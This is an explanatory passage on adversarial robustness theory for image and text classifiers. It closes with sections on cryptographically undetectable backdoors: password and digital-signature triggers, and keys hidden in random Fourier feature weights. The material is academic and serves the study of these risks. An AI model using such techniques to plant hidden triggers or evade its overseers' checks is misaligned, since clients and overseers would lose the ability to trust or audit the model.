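High-resolution images are often easier to attack than small ones, which might suggest that robustness is fundamentally harder in higher dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues tested this idea with a thought experiment that replaces each pixel of the 28 × 28 MNIST images with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 4, the number of dimensions rises from 784 to 12,544, but the images contain no new information.

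They proved that enlarging images by copying each pixel b² times leaves the limit on robustness unchanged, provided the attack budget grows in proportion to the images' ℓ2 length. If every classifier for the original images is open to attack on a share p of a class at an ℓ2 budget of ε, then every classifier for the enlarged images is open to attack on at least the same share at a budget of bε, and the converse also holds. The larger budget is a fair comparison because the enlargement also multiplies each image's ℓ2 length by b.

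The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. Any classifier for enlarged images can classify a small image if one enlarges it first. Enlarging turns a change of length ε into one of length bε, so any attack that fools the combined system also fools the large-image classifier inside it. In the other direction, a small-image classifier can classify a large image if one first averages each block down to a single pixel. Averaging turns a change of length bε into one of length ε or less, so the combined system is at least as robust as the small-image classifier inside it.

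Shafahi and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, networks for enlarged digits were much easier to fool than networks for the original digits. With adversarial training, the size of the perturbation needed to fool the networks doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from how they were trained.

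Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. The two problems have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to a lower fundamental limit on robustness for CIFAR-10, whose images are more varied and have a smaller density bound. Sample-based estimates make that doubtful for small changes, because Mahloujifar and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 error region that expanded only from 5.1% to 6.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.98. The CIFAR-10 networks may instead be easier to fool because robust classification is harder to learn for complex images.

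### Small volume and separated classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability on a set of very small volume. They call such a class "concentrated", but this is different from concentration of measure, which makes robustness harder. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the term "localized", which avoids the confusion.

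The theorem applies to images scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier fails on at most a fraction δ of the data under perturbations of ℓ2 size up to ε. Then, for at least one class, at least 1 − δ of the class lies in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, this holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ.

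In the proof, the safe members of a class must lie more than ε inside the region with its label, so they must fit into what is left after a layer of thickness ε is removed from that region. In high dimensions, removing this layer removes almost all of the volume. With 3,072 dimensions, for example, a ball that loses 1% of its radius keeps 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a general result about the volumes of expanded sets, implies that no other region inside the ball keeps a larger share when it loses a layer of the same thickness.

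Localization is a weak condition in high dimensions, since even modest restrictions on the pixels confine a class to a tiny fraction of the cube's volume. It is also not enough to make a robust classifier possible, because all the classes could occupy the same small set.

Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore requires the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then label every point within ε of a set with that set's class, adjusting where these regions overlap, and fail on at most a share δ + γ of the data. This construction relies on the separation between the sets and never uses their volume.

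They give an example on the sphere for which Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing. One class occupies a cap of radius 0.1 around a point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The first class becomes infinitely dense at P, so the bound on its density that the theorem relies on is infinite. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere, a classifier could still put its boundary at a distance of 0.5 from P. Members of the first class would then be at least 0.4 from the boundary, and almost all of the second class would be about 1.57 from P, so perturbations of up to 0.1 would almost never change the classifier's output for either class.

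Pal and colleagues' general result, like the half-space estimates, shows only that a robust classifier exists. They also built one for data near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces and proved that it resists some changes to MNIST images that a standard certified defence cannot handle.

### Real images at higher resolution

Enlarging an image of a digit adds no new detail, whereas a higher-resolution photograph contains more. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) used three sets of high-resolution pictures, showing vegetable seeds, food, and the output of ten AI image generators. The task for the third set is to identify which generator made each image. They shrank each picture to several sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but kept the subject the same.

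They first estimated how much of the pixel cube each class fills. They drew a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and calculated the box's volume. For the seed classes, the typical side of the box was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and about 0.05 at 96 × 96, compared with 1 for the full cube. The food and generator classes also became more localized as resolution rose.

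With boxes this small, the cube theorem gives no useful guarantee for these images. For an average seed class at 32 × 32, the guarantee applies only once the mean squared change per value reaches about 0.25, equivalent to a typical change of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 96 × 96, the threshold is about 0.93, close to the largest change possible. The attacks in the study typically needed a mean squared change of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴.

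The volume estimates are rough because measuring a box in 27,648 dimensions takes more than 27,648 images per class, and the seed dataset has only 300. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added rotated, cropped and filtered copies to reach that number. At 96 × 96 they still had barely more images than dimensions, which may have made some sides of the box too short and exaggerated the trend. The conclusion about the cube theorem would hold even if the estimates were far off, because 10⁻⁴ is so much smaller than 0.25. But small boxes don't show that the classes are far apart, and the study treats that question as generally intractable for real images.

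They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four image sizes and four defence settings (including no defence) on each dataset. For each network, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image size increased from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this figure for the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on food, 15 on seeds and over 20 on the generator task. Averaged over target labels, the mean squared change needed to force a particular wrong label was only about two to four times as large.

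The real classes therefore moved further from the theorem's assumptions as resolution rose, while the networks became easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't settle whether the data's geometry or the networks caused this. The averaging step in the enlarged-digit proof suggests that the networks did. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block and pass the resulting 64 × 64 image to a smaller classifier. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this system would take at least as large a change as fooling the smaller classifier directly. A fundamental limit therefore can't explain why the higher-resolution networks were easier to fool, although shrinking the images may reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

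### Human vision as an existence proof

Pal and colleagues also note that people classify natural images well and seem to resist small changes to them. The geometric theorems apply to people too, so they cannot rule out robustness for the images and perturbation budgets at which people are robust.

Human robustness is hard to measure. An attacker can calculate which pixel changes will most affect a network, but nobody can do this for a human brain. Most evidence of human robustness comes from showing people images changed to fool networks, and other changes may affect people more.

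Adversarial images have some influence on people too. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) used altered digits that people still read correctly. When asked to guess the machine's wrong answer, 89% of participants did better than chance, which shows that people can detect some of what misled the machine. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports a stronger effect. People who saw altered images only briefly made more errors, and the changes pushed their wrong answers towards the class the attacker had chosen.

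*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found a much larger effect by using adversarially trained networks to design the changes. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. The images had 150,528 values and the largest ℓ2 budget was 30, a typical change of about 0.08 per value. Changes designed with an ordinary network had little effect, but with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

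Images had to be changed about twice as much to disrupt people as to cause the same disruption in a separately trained copy of the network. People may be more fragile than this suggests, since the researchers could only attack them indirectly.

A budget of 30 is large, however, since changing every value in one of these images by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only about 12. A typical change of about 0.008 per value, roughly a tenth of the change in the human experiment, made the most robust food classifier at 400 × 400 pixels fail on 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The comparison is loose because the images and tasks differ, but it leaves a range of budgets in which people may be robust and trained networks are not.

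It is also unclear whether the people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment made mistakes, because human judgement usually defines the true class of a photograph. If most viewers see a cat in an altered picture of a dog, the picture may now count as a cat, which would make "cat" the correct answer under the error-region definition. The experiment would then show that pictures of different animals can be within 30 of each other, and a classifier that agrees with people about both pictures would have to change its answer too. Human vision is therefore good evidence that robustness is possible against changes too small to alter what people see, but not against every change within a budget of 30.

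### Text

For text, a natural measure of change is the Hamming distance, which here counts the words an attacker replaces. The theorem for product spaces uses this distance and can handle discrete inputs such as words. Shafahi and colleagues' ℓ0 theorem doesn't apply to such inputs because it assumes continuous values with a bounded density. Representing each word by a number puts all the probability on isolated points, where the density is infinite.

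The product-space theorem does not apply to real text because it assumes that the words are independent, and grammar, topic and language make them depend on one another. If the words were independent and a classifier had an error rate of 1%, an attacker could turn 99% of 1,000-word texts into misclassified ones by replacing at most 96 words in each.

Dependence can remove this guarantee completely. Suppose 1% of documents are in Welsh, the rest are in English, and a classifier is wrong exactly when a document is written entirely in Welsh. Its error rate is 1%, but an attacker would have to replace nearly every word of an English document to cause an error. In real documents, words depend on each other less strongly than this, and real classifiers' errors are less neatly separated from the other inputs, so some concentration may remain, but the theorem doesn't show how much.

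Even if words were independent, the theorem would not be very informative about short texts. The attacker's budget grows with the square root of the text's length, so it covers a larger share of a short text than of a long one. At a 1% error rate, the same calculation allows the attacker to replace 13 words of a 20-word sentence. That is usually enough to write a different sentence, whose correct label may also be different. Adding a single "not" can also reverse a sentence's meaning, so a small Hamming distance doesn't ensure that the true class stays the same.

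## When a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn

Prescott and colleagues' estimates allow for a robust accuracy of about 93.7% on CIFAR-10, but no trained classifier comes close. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Other theorems suggest two more possible reasons, that networks may be too small or that robustness may require giving up some ordinary accuracy.

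### The cost in data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in d dimensions. Class +1 has mean θ, a vector of d numbers that are each typically about 1 in size, and class −1 has mean −θ. Each example is its class mean plus Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The noise has standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4), so in high dimensions it is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate. The learner doesn't know θ.

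One labelled example is still enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a rough estimate of θ, then labels each new input by the sign of its inner product with that estimate. The signal contributes about d to the inner product, and the noise mostly cancels.

An attacker who may shift every coordinate by ε can flip the sign of this sum. Each shift changes the sum by up to ε times the size of the estimate's matching coordinate, and after one example these coordinates are mostly noise of size σ. The attacker can therefore move the sum by about ε·σ·d, which exceeds d once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the estimate by √n, so a constant multiple of ε²√d examples is enough for 99% robust accuracy.

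Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can do much better. If θ is random and the learner has fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, its expected robust accuracy is barely above 50%. Let z be the best estimate of θ from the data. Given the data, new members of class +1 are spread around z and new members of class −1 around −z. With few examples, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract z from members of class +1 and add it to members of class −1. Both classes are then centred on zero with the same spread, and no classifier learned from the data can tell them apart.

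For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so if photographs behaved like this model, robustness would multiply the data requirement by roughly that factor. The Gaussian noise is the most doubtful premise, as Schmidt and colleagues show with a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy in this model, and also for robust accuracy. The classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1. The pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the data that networks needed for robustness there, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

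Their experiments on CIFAR-10 do suggest that robustness failed to generalize. A network that resisted attack on nearly all its training images did so on only 47% of test images, although it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

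Bubeck and colleagues prove that if every task in a family has a robust classifier, a learner with unlimited computing time needs at most a number of examples roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. The learner tests every candidate on the data, and a bad candidate is unlikely to do well on many examples. In the Gaussian model, this takes about d examples. For images from a generating network, the logarithm is at most about the number of weights times the number of layers, up to a further logarithmic factor. Bubeck and colleagues count this as evidence against a shortage of data, but for a generator with tens of millions of weights, the limit would be far above CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

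The logarithm can also be enormous. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a "No Free Robustness" theorem for a family of tasks in which one fragile coordinate always reveals the label. The other coordinates also determine the label robustly, through an arbitrary rule that differs between tasks. An ordinary learner can classify every unperturbed input correctly by using the fragile coordinate. Each task has a fully robust classifier, but the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm, averaged over the tasks, is below 51%, because training examples of an arbitrary rule give no information about its value on other inputs. As with the "no free lunch" theorems, the result depends on averaging over rules with no structure.

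Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into ordinary mistakes and answers that change under attack. Measuring the second part takes no labels, since it only compares the classifier's answers before and after the attack. They conclude that robust learning can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning if unlabelled examples are plentiful. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes an earlier proof that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

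### The cost in computation

The main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues concerns statistical-query learners. Such a learner queries the average of some quantity over each class and gets an answer that may be slightly off, but it has no access to individual examples. Many standard methods fit this description, though nearest-neighbour methods do not. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, fits because each step follows an average over the data.

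The theorem describes a family of two-class tasks in d dimensions with three properties:

- a simple linear classifier separates the classes, and an efficient algorithm can learn it;
- a robust classifier exists, and a learner with unlimited computing time could find it from a number of examples proportional to d;
- any statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries (in a power of d) to find a robust classifier, even if the answers are extremely precise.

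One such task starts with a Gaussian cloud and a few secret directions chosen at random. Along each secret direction, a comb of narrow spikes replaces the bell curve. The two classes have different combs, with the spikes of one falling between the spikes of the other. Both combs match the bell curve in mean, variance and many higher moments. Someone who knows the secret directions can tell which comb an input came from, and a small change to the input won't move enough coordinates from one comb to the other to hide the class. A learner who doesn't know the directions has to guess them, because almost any average it measures matches that of a plain Gaussian cloud.

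In the construction so far, even ordinary classification is hard, so Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A learner can then reach perfect ordinary accuracy by using that coordinate alone. But an attacker with a budget above ρ can erase the difference, so a robust learner still has to find the secret directions.

The proof needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only statistical-query learners. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee et al., 2018), instead proves hardness under a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in its task tolerates changes comparable in size to the examples themselves.

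The weak point is the step from these tasks to natural ones. A task designed so that no simple average reveals its robust structure doesn't show that the same is true of photographs. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis. Once the budget exceeds ρ, an efficient learner can do barely better than guessing on the constructed task. But on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, gradient descent has produced networks with a robust accuracy of about 75%.

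### The cost in parameters

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) considers the size of the network. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is small and the function outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker has to move an input a long way to reverse the output.

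The theorem applies to n training examples in d dimensions whose labels contain some randomness. Let σ² now be the variance of that label noise, the part of the label that the input doesn't determine. Suppose a model with p parameters fits the training labels with a mean squared error of at most σ² − γ, so that it has partly memorized the noise. With high probability, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

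L ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p).

A model needs only about n parameters to fit n labels, but at that size L is of order √d. To keep L constant, the model needs about n·d parameters.

The proof combines concentration of measure with counting. In a concentrated space, a smooth function is nearly constant, so if its Lipschitz constant is L, either the share of inputs where it is near +1 or the share where it is near −1 must be below about exp(−d/L²). If the labels are random, the chance that one fixed function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. Unless p is at least about nd/L², there are too few of these functions for any to be likely to fit all the labels. The bound is close to the best possible, because a smooth function with a small bump at each training example fits all the labels with n(d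 + 1) parameters.

For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Some networks are already larger. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) list a standard design with 267 million parameters and train another with 316 million.

The raw number of pixel values probably overstates d, however. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than static does, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. The requirement then falls in proportion:

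| Effective dimension | Parameters for 50,000 images |
|---|---|
| 3,072 (every pixel value) | 154 million |
| 1,000 | 50 million |
| 100 | 5 million |
| 40 | 2 million |

If the effective dimension were 100, even the smallest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, with 6 million parameters, would be large enough to satisfy the bound.

Nobody knows the right dimension to use. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, but they base their projection on a dimension only a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 or so values in each image. The projection is 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, far more than the 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust networks of the time, and they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet for this reason. With a dimension of 40, the same formula gives about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, which those networks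 already had. Data packed into a smaller region also behave as if they had a higher dimension, which further complicates the choice. On MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, while in earlier experiments robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters. They call the whole comparison highly speculative.

The assumption of label noise is even more doubtful. The theorem requires it because a small, smooth and perfectly accurate model might exist if the labels had no noise. People rarely disagree about what a CIFAR-10 image shows, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively count the hard part of the learning problem as noise. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to more kinds of data, including dependent examples, and restates the original theorem with explicit constants. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, that version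 applies only if the noise level σ² is at least about 0.69, which for two classes means randomly flipping about 22% of the labels. A sharper proof might lower this threshold, but the current guarantee doesn't cover CIFAR-10.

A developer can also avoid the bound by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could do this, and that other researchers have found that early stopping helps robustness.

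### The claimed conflict with accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which the most accurate classifier can't be robust, however much data or computation the learner has. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but if η is at least 3/√d, the sign of their average matches the label over 99% of the time.

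An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift every weak feature from an average of η to −η, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. For d = 3,071 this takes a budget of 0.11, while the strong feature has size 1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary and robust accuracy.

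The 19 comes from how a classifier must treat the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier with a 1% error rate can be wrong on at most a fifth of them, so it follows the weak features on at least four fifths. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the altered input looks just like a member of the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier therefore still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer.

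Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes don't overlap in this way. Since a gap of 2ε between classes is enough for a classifier to be both robust and perfectly accurate, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the closest training image of another class:

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Required distance 2ε | Smallest distance found |
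|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes. Distances between training images were similar, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images in the last two datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy isn't intrinsic to image classification.

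These distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because a finite sample in many dimensions is sparse. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' task with 3,071 weak features. Two random examples nearly always differ by a lot in at least one feature, so the smallest ℓ∞ distance between the classes would almost certainly be above 3.5. The required distance is only about 0.22, so the sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about the full distribution depends on their samples being representative of it.

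Their training experiments are more informative about where current methods fail. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the robust test accuracy of their best method from 48.6% to 52.3% and also slightly raised its ordinary accuracy. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, better generalization couldn't improve both accuracies at once beyond a certain point, but these networks had evidently not reached such a point.

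### Robust accuracy and its projected limit

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 robust models from its listings. The best CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Schmidt and colleagues reported 47% in 2018, the best published figure at the time, though they used a weaker attack. The record reached 71% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74% in 2024. None of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's compilation dates from after 2024, so either progress has slowed or developers have stopped submitting their models. On ImageNet, the 30 listed models average 46.69% robust accuracy at the smaller budget of 4/255.

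Robust models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The best robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel found that, across all the ImageNet models, robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the counterpart was trained with its original recipe, and a better recipe exists.

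Bartoldson and colleagues also studied how robust accuracy grows with scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. In a small study, they estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly 10% of these no longer fit their original label. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the way the benchmark counts mistakes.

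Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The study's best model took over 10²¹ operations, so this is up to a billion times as many. The projection extends a fitted curve far beyond the data, and a better algorithm would change the curve.

The best model is therefore about 15 points below the projected plateau and 18 points below the geometric ceiling of 93.7%. Taken literally, the size bound explains none of this gap, since the largest networks already exceed 1.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues beat an earlier record by about one point using the same amount of computation and a network a third of the size. Lost ordinary accuracy explains almost none of the gap either, because the best model's ordinary accuracy is about equal to the geometric ceiling. Nearly all of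 the 18 points come from images that the model classifies correctly until someone attacks them.

A shortage of data could explain the whole gap, because robust networks do far better on training images than on new ones. The Gaussian theorem can't confirm this, since its factor of about 55 comes from a model that photographs don't follow. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set, and it still fell well short of the plateau. But synthetic images may help less than new photographs would. Computational hardness could also explain the whole gap. Showing this would require a proof of hardness for a distribution that resembles photographs, and researchers don't agree on what such a distribution looks like.

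## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Hard computational problems may keep an honest developer from finding a robust classifier, and they can also help a dishonest developer hide tampering from a client. In the loan example, the bank receives a finished model and has to decide whether to trust it. Goldwasser and colleagues make this question precise by comparing the training procedure the bank ordered with the one the firm secretly ran.

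### Two training procedures and a tester

The honest procedure, Train, takes training examples and returns a classifier h. The dishonest procedure, Backdoor, takes examples from the same source and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input x into a triggered input x′ that is within a fixed distance of x but that h̃ labels differently.

Both procedures make random choices, so each can produce many different models. A tester receives one model and guesses which procedure made it. The backdoor is undetectable if the two procedures' models are computationally indistinguishable, so that every efficient tester guesses "tampered" almost equally often for both. The two main versions of the definition differ in what the tester may see:

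- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can tell the two procedures apart by submitting inputs and observing the outputs.
- A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can tell them apart even from a complete description of the model, including every weight.

The bank's check on past applications is weaker than either kind of test, because it only measures average accuracy. A tester with query access can run the same check, so a backdoor that is undetectable in either sense can't noticeably reduce accuracy.

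Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on the honest training procedure the model is compared against. A model full of scrambled code would look suspicious if the bank had ordered ordinary training, but not if the firm's honestly trained models also contained scrambled code.

Another property, non-replicability, is defined by comparing two outsiders who both have the tampered model but not the key. Only one of them can also send the firm any inputs and get triggered versions back. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access gives that outsider almost no advantage in producing a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels. The definition compares two outsiders because the model may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which either of them might find without the firm's help. A firm that sells loan approvals would want this property because it stops customers from working out the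 trigger and selling approvals themselves.

### Backdoors, adversarial examples and biases

A trigger only has to change the model's label, so a triggered input always meets the prediction-change definition of an adversarial example. If the model was right about x and the true class stays the same, it is wrong about the triggered input. If the model was wrong about x and there are only two labels, the trigger corrects the mistake.

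A backdoor differs from an ordinary adversarial example mainly in that someone planted it and holds a key to it. Ordinary adversarial examples arise unintentionally, and anyone who studies the model may find them. A training method that prevents them offers no protection against backdoors if the firm training the model uses a different method, or uses the right one with rigged random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues add that triggers can be much smaller than natural adversarial changes. For inputs with d values, they estimate the natural change at about √d and the trigger at about d^ε, where ε is here a small positive number that the firm can choose. If d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the natural change is about 100 and the trigger about 10. But geometry guarantees only that every classifier on suitably spread data has an adversarial example within about √d. A particular classifier may have much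 closer ones, so the comparison doesn't show that a trigger is smaller than the changes an outsider could find.

A loan model might pick up an accidental bias from past decisions and refuse more applicants from one district than their repayment records justify. This bias affects many ordinary applications, so the bank can find it by comparing approval rates, whereas a backdoor leaves all such averages practically unchanged.

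### A signature as the trigger

The simplest backdoor is a password. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that checks the least significant bits of its input for a secret string. If the string is there, the model outputs whatever label the input specifies. With a random 128-bit password, a tester who makes a trillion queries has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of guessing it. More computing power doesn't help, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the password. Black-box undetectability on its own therefore needs no hardness assumption.

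A password has two weaknesses as a backdoor trigger. It appears in the model's code, so anyone who reads the code can find and use it. It also appears in every triggered input, so a customer who buys one approval can copy the password and sell approvals to others.

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which its holder can use to sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check that a signature fits a message. The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures for many messages they chose. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

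The tampered model treats one part of every input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the label specified in the input. Otherwise it gives the same label as the original classifier. To trigger the backdoor, the firm signs the application together with the desired label and writes the signature into the part of the input reserved for it.

The change can be tiny. A 512-bit signature and a one-bit label fit into the lowest bits of 513 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each value changes by at most 1/255, far below the usual budget of 8/255, and the change's ℓ2 norm is at most 0.09, far below the usual 0.5.

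The proof of undetectability is a reduction showing that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also forge a signature. The original and tampered classifiers agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester with only query access cannot tell them apart without submitting an input that contains one. A forger could run the tester, answer its queries with the original classifier, and use the verification key to check each query for a valid signature. If the tester had a noticeable chance of detecting the backdoor, the forger would have a noticeable chance of finding a valid signature among the tester's queries, without the signing key. Since forgery is infeasible, detecting the backdoor through queries is infeasible too.

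The construction works for every training procedure. It is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered applications does not let an outsider make new ones. Each triggered application is a signed message, and the signature scheme stays secure even when an attacker has seen such messages. The signature covers the rest of the application, so it becomes invalid if a customer copies it onto a friend's form.

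But the backdoor isn't white-box undetectable. Someone who reads the code can find a signature check, which ordinary training would not produce. That reader would know about the tampering but couldn't trigger the backdoor, because the code contains only the verification key. The bank could then reject the model or try to remove the check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network with only a few layers can perform this check, so it might not stand out inside a large network, but they don't prove that a careful reader would miss it.

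### A secret in the random weights

To deceive someone who reads the weights, the firm needs weights that look just like honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier has a single hidden layer of m features,

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, gᵢ·x is its inner product with the input, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training leaves all these random numbers alone. It only chooses the output weights w₁, …, wₘ, and the label is the sign of the sum w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

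The firm's key is a secret list of d numbers, s. The firm draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a half-integer, such as −1/2, 3/2 or 7/2. It triggers the backdoor by adding s to the input. If gᵢ·s = 7/2, for example, adding s advances the cosine's angle by three and a half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. Every feature changes sign in this way, so the sum does too, and the label flips. Because the products are only approximately half-integers, the proof also assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero.

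Anyone who knew s could detect the tampering at once. With honest weights, gᵢ·s is within 0.01 of a half-integer only about 2% of the time, so the chance that this happens for all of 1,000 features is about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹. A tester who doesn't know s has to find that direction first. Along s, the lists gᵢ cluster in narrow, evenly spaced spikes under a bell curve, much like the data along the secret directions in the hard learning task of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn. Here too, the variance barely differs from that of honest draws, so comparing variances in different directions doesn't help the tester find s.

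Detecting such a comb is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. In its original form, a solver sees many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of Gaussian numbers, and must decide whether every z is a random number between 0 and 1 or the fractional part of s·y plus a little noise, for a secret s. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that this problem is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. Keeping only the pairs with z close to 1/2 leaves lists y whose products with s cluster around half-integers, and these are the lists the firm needs.

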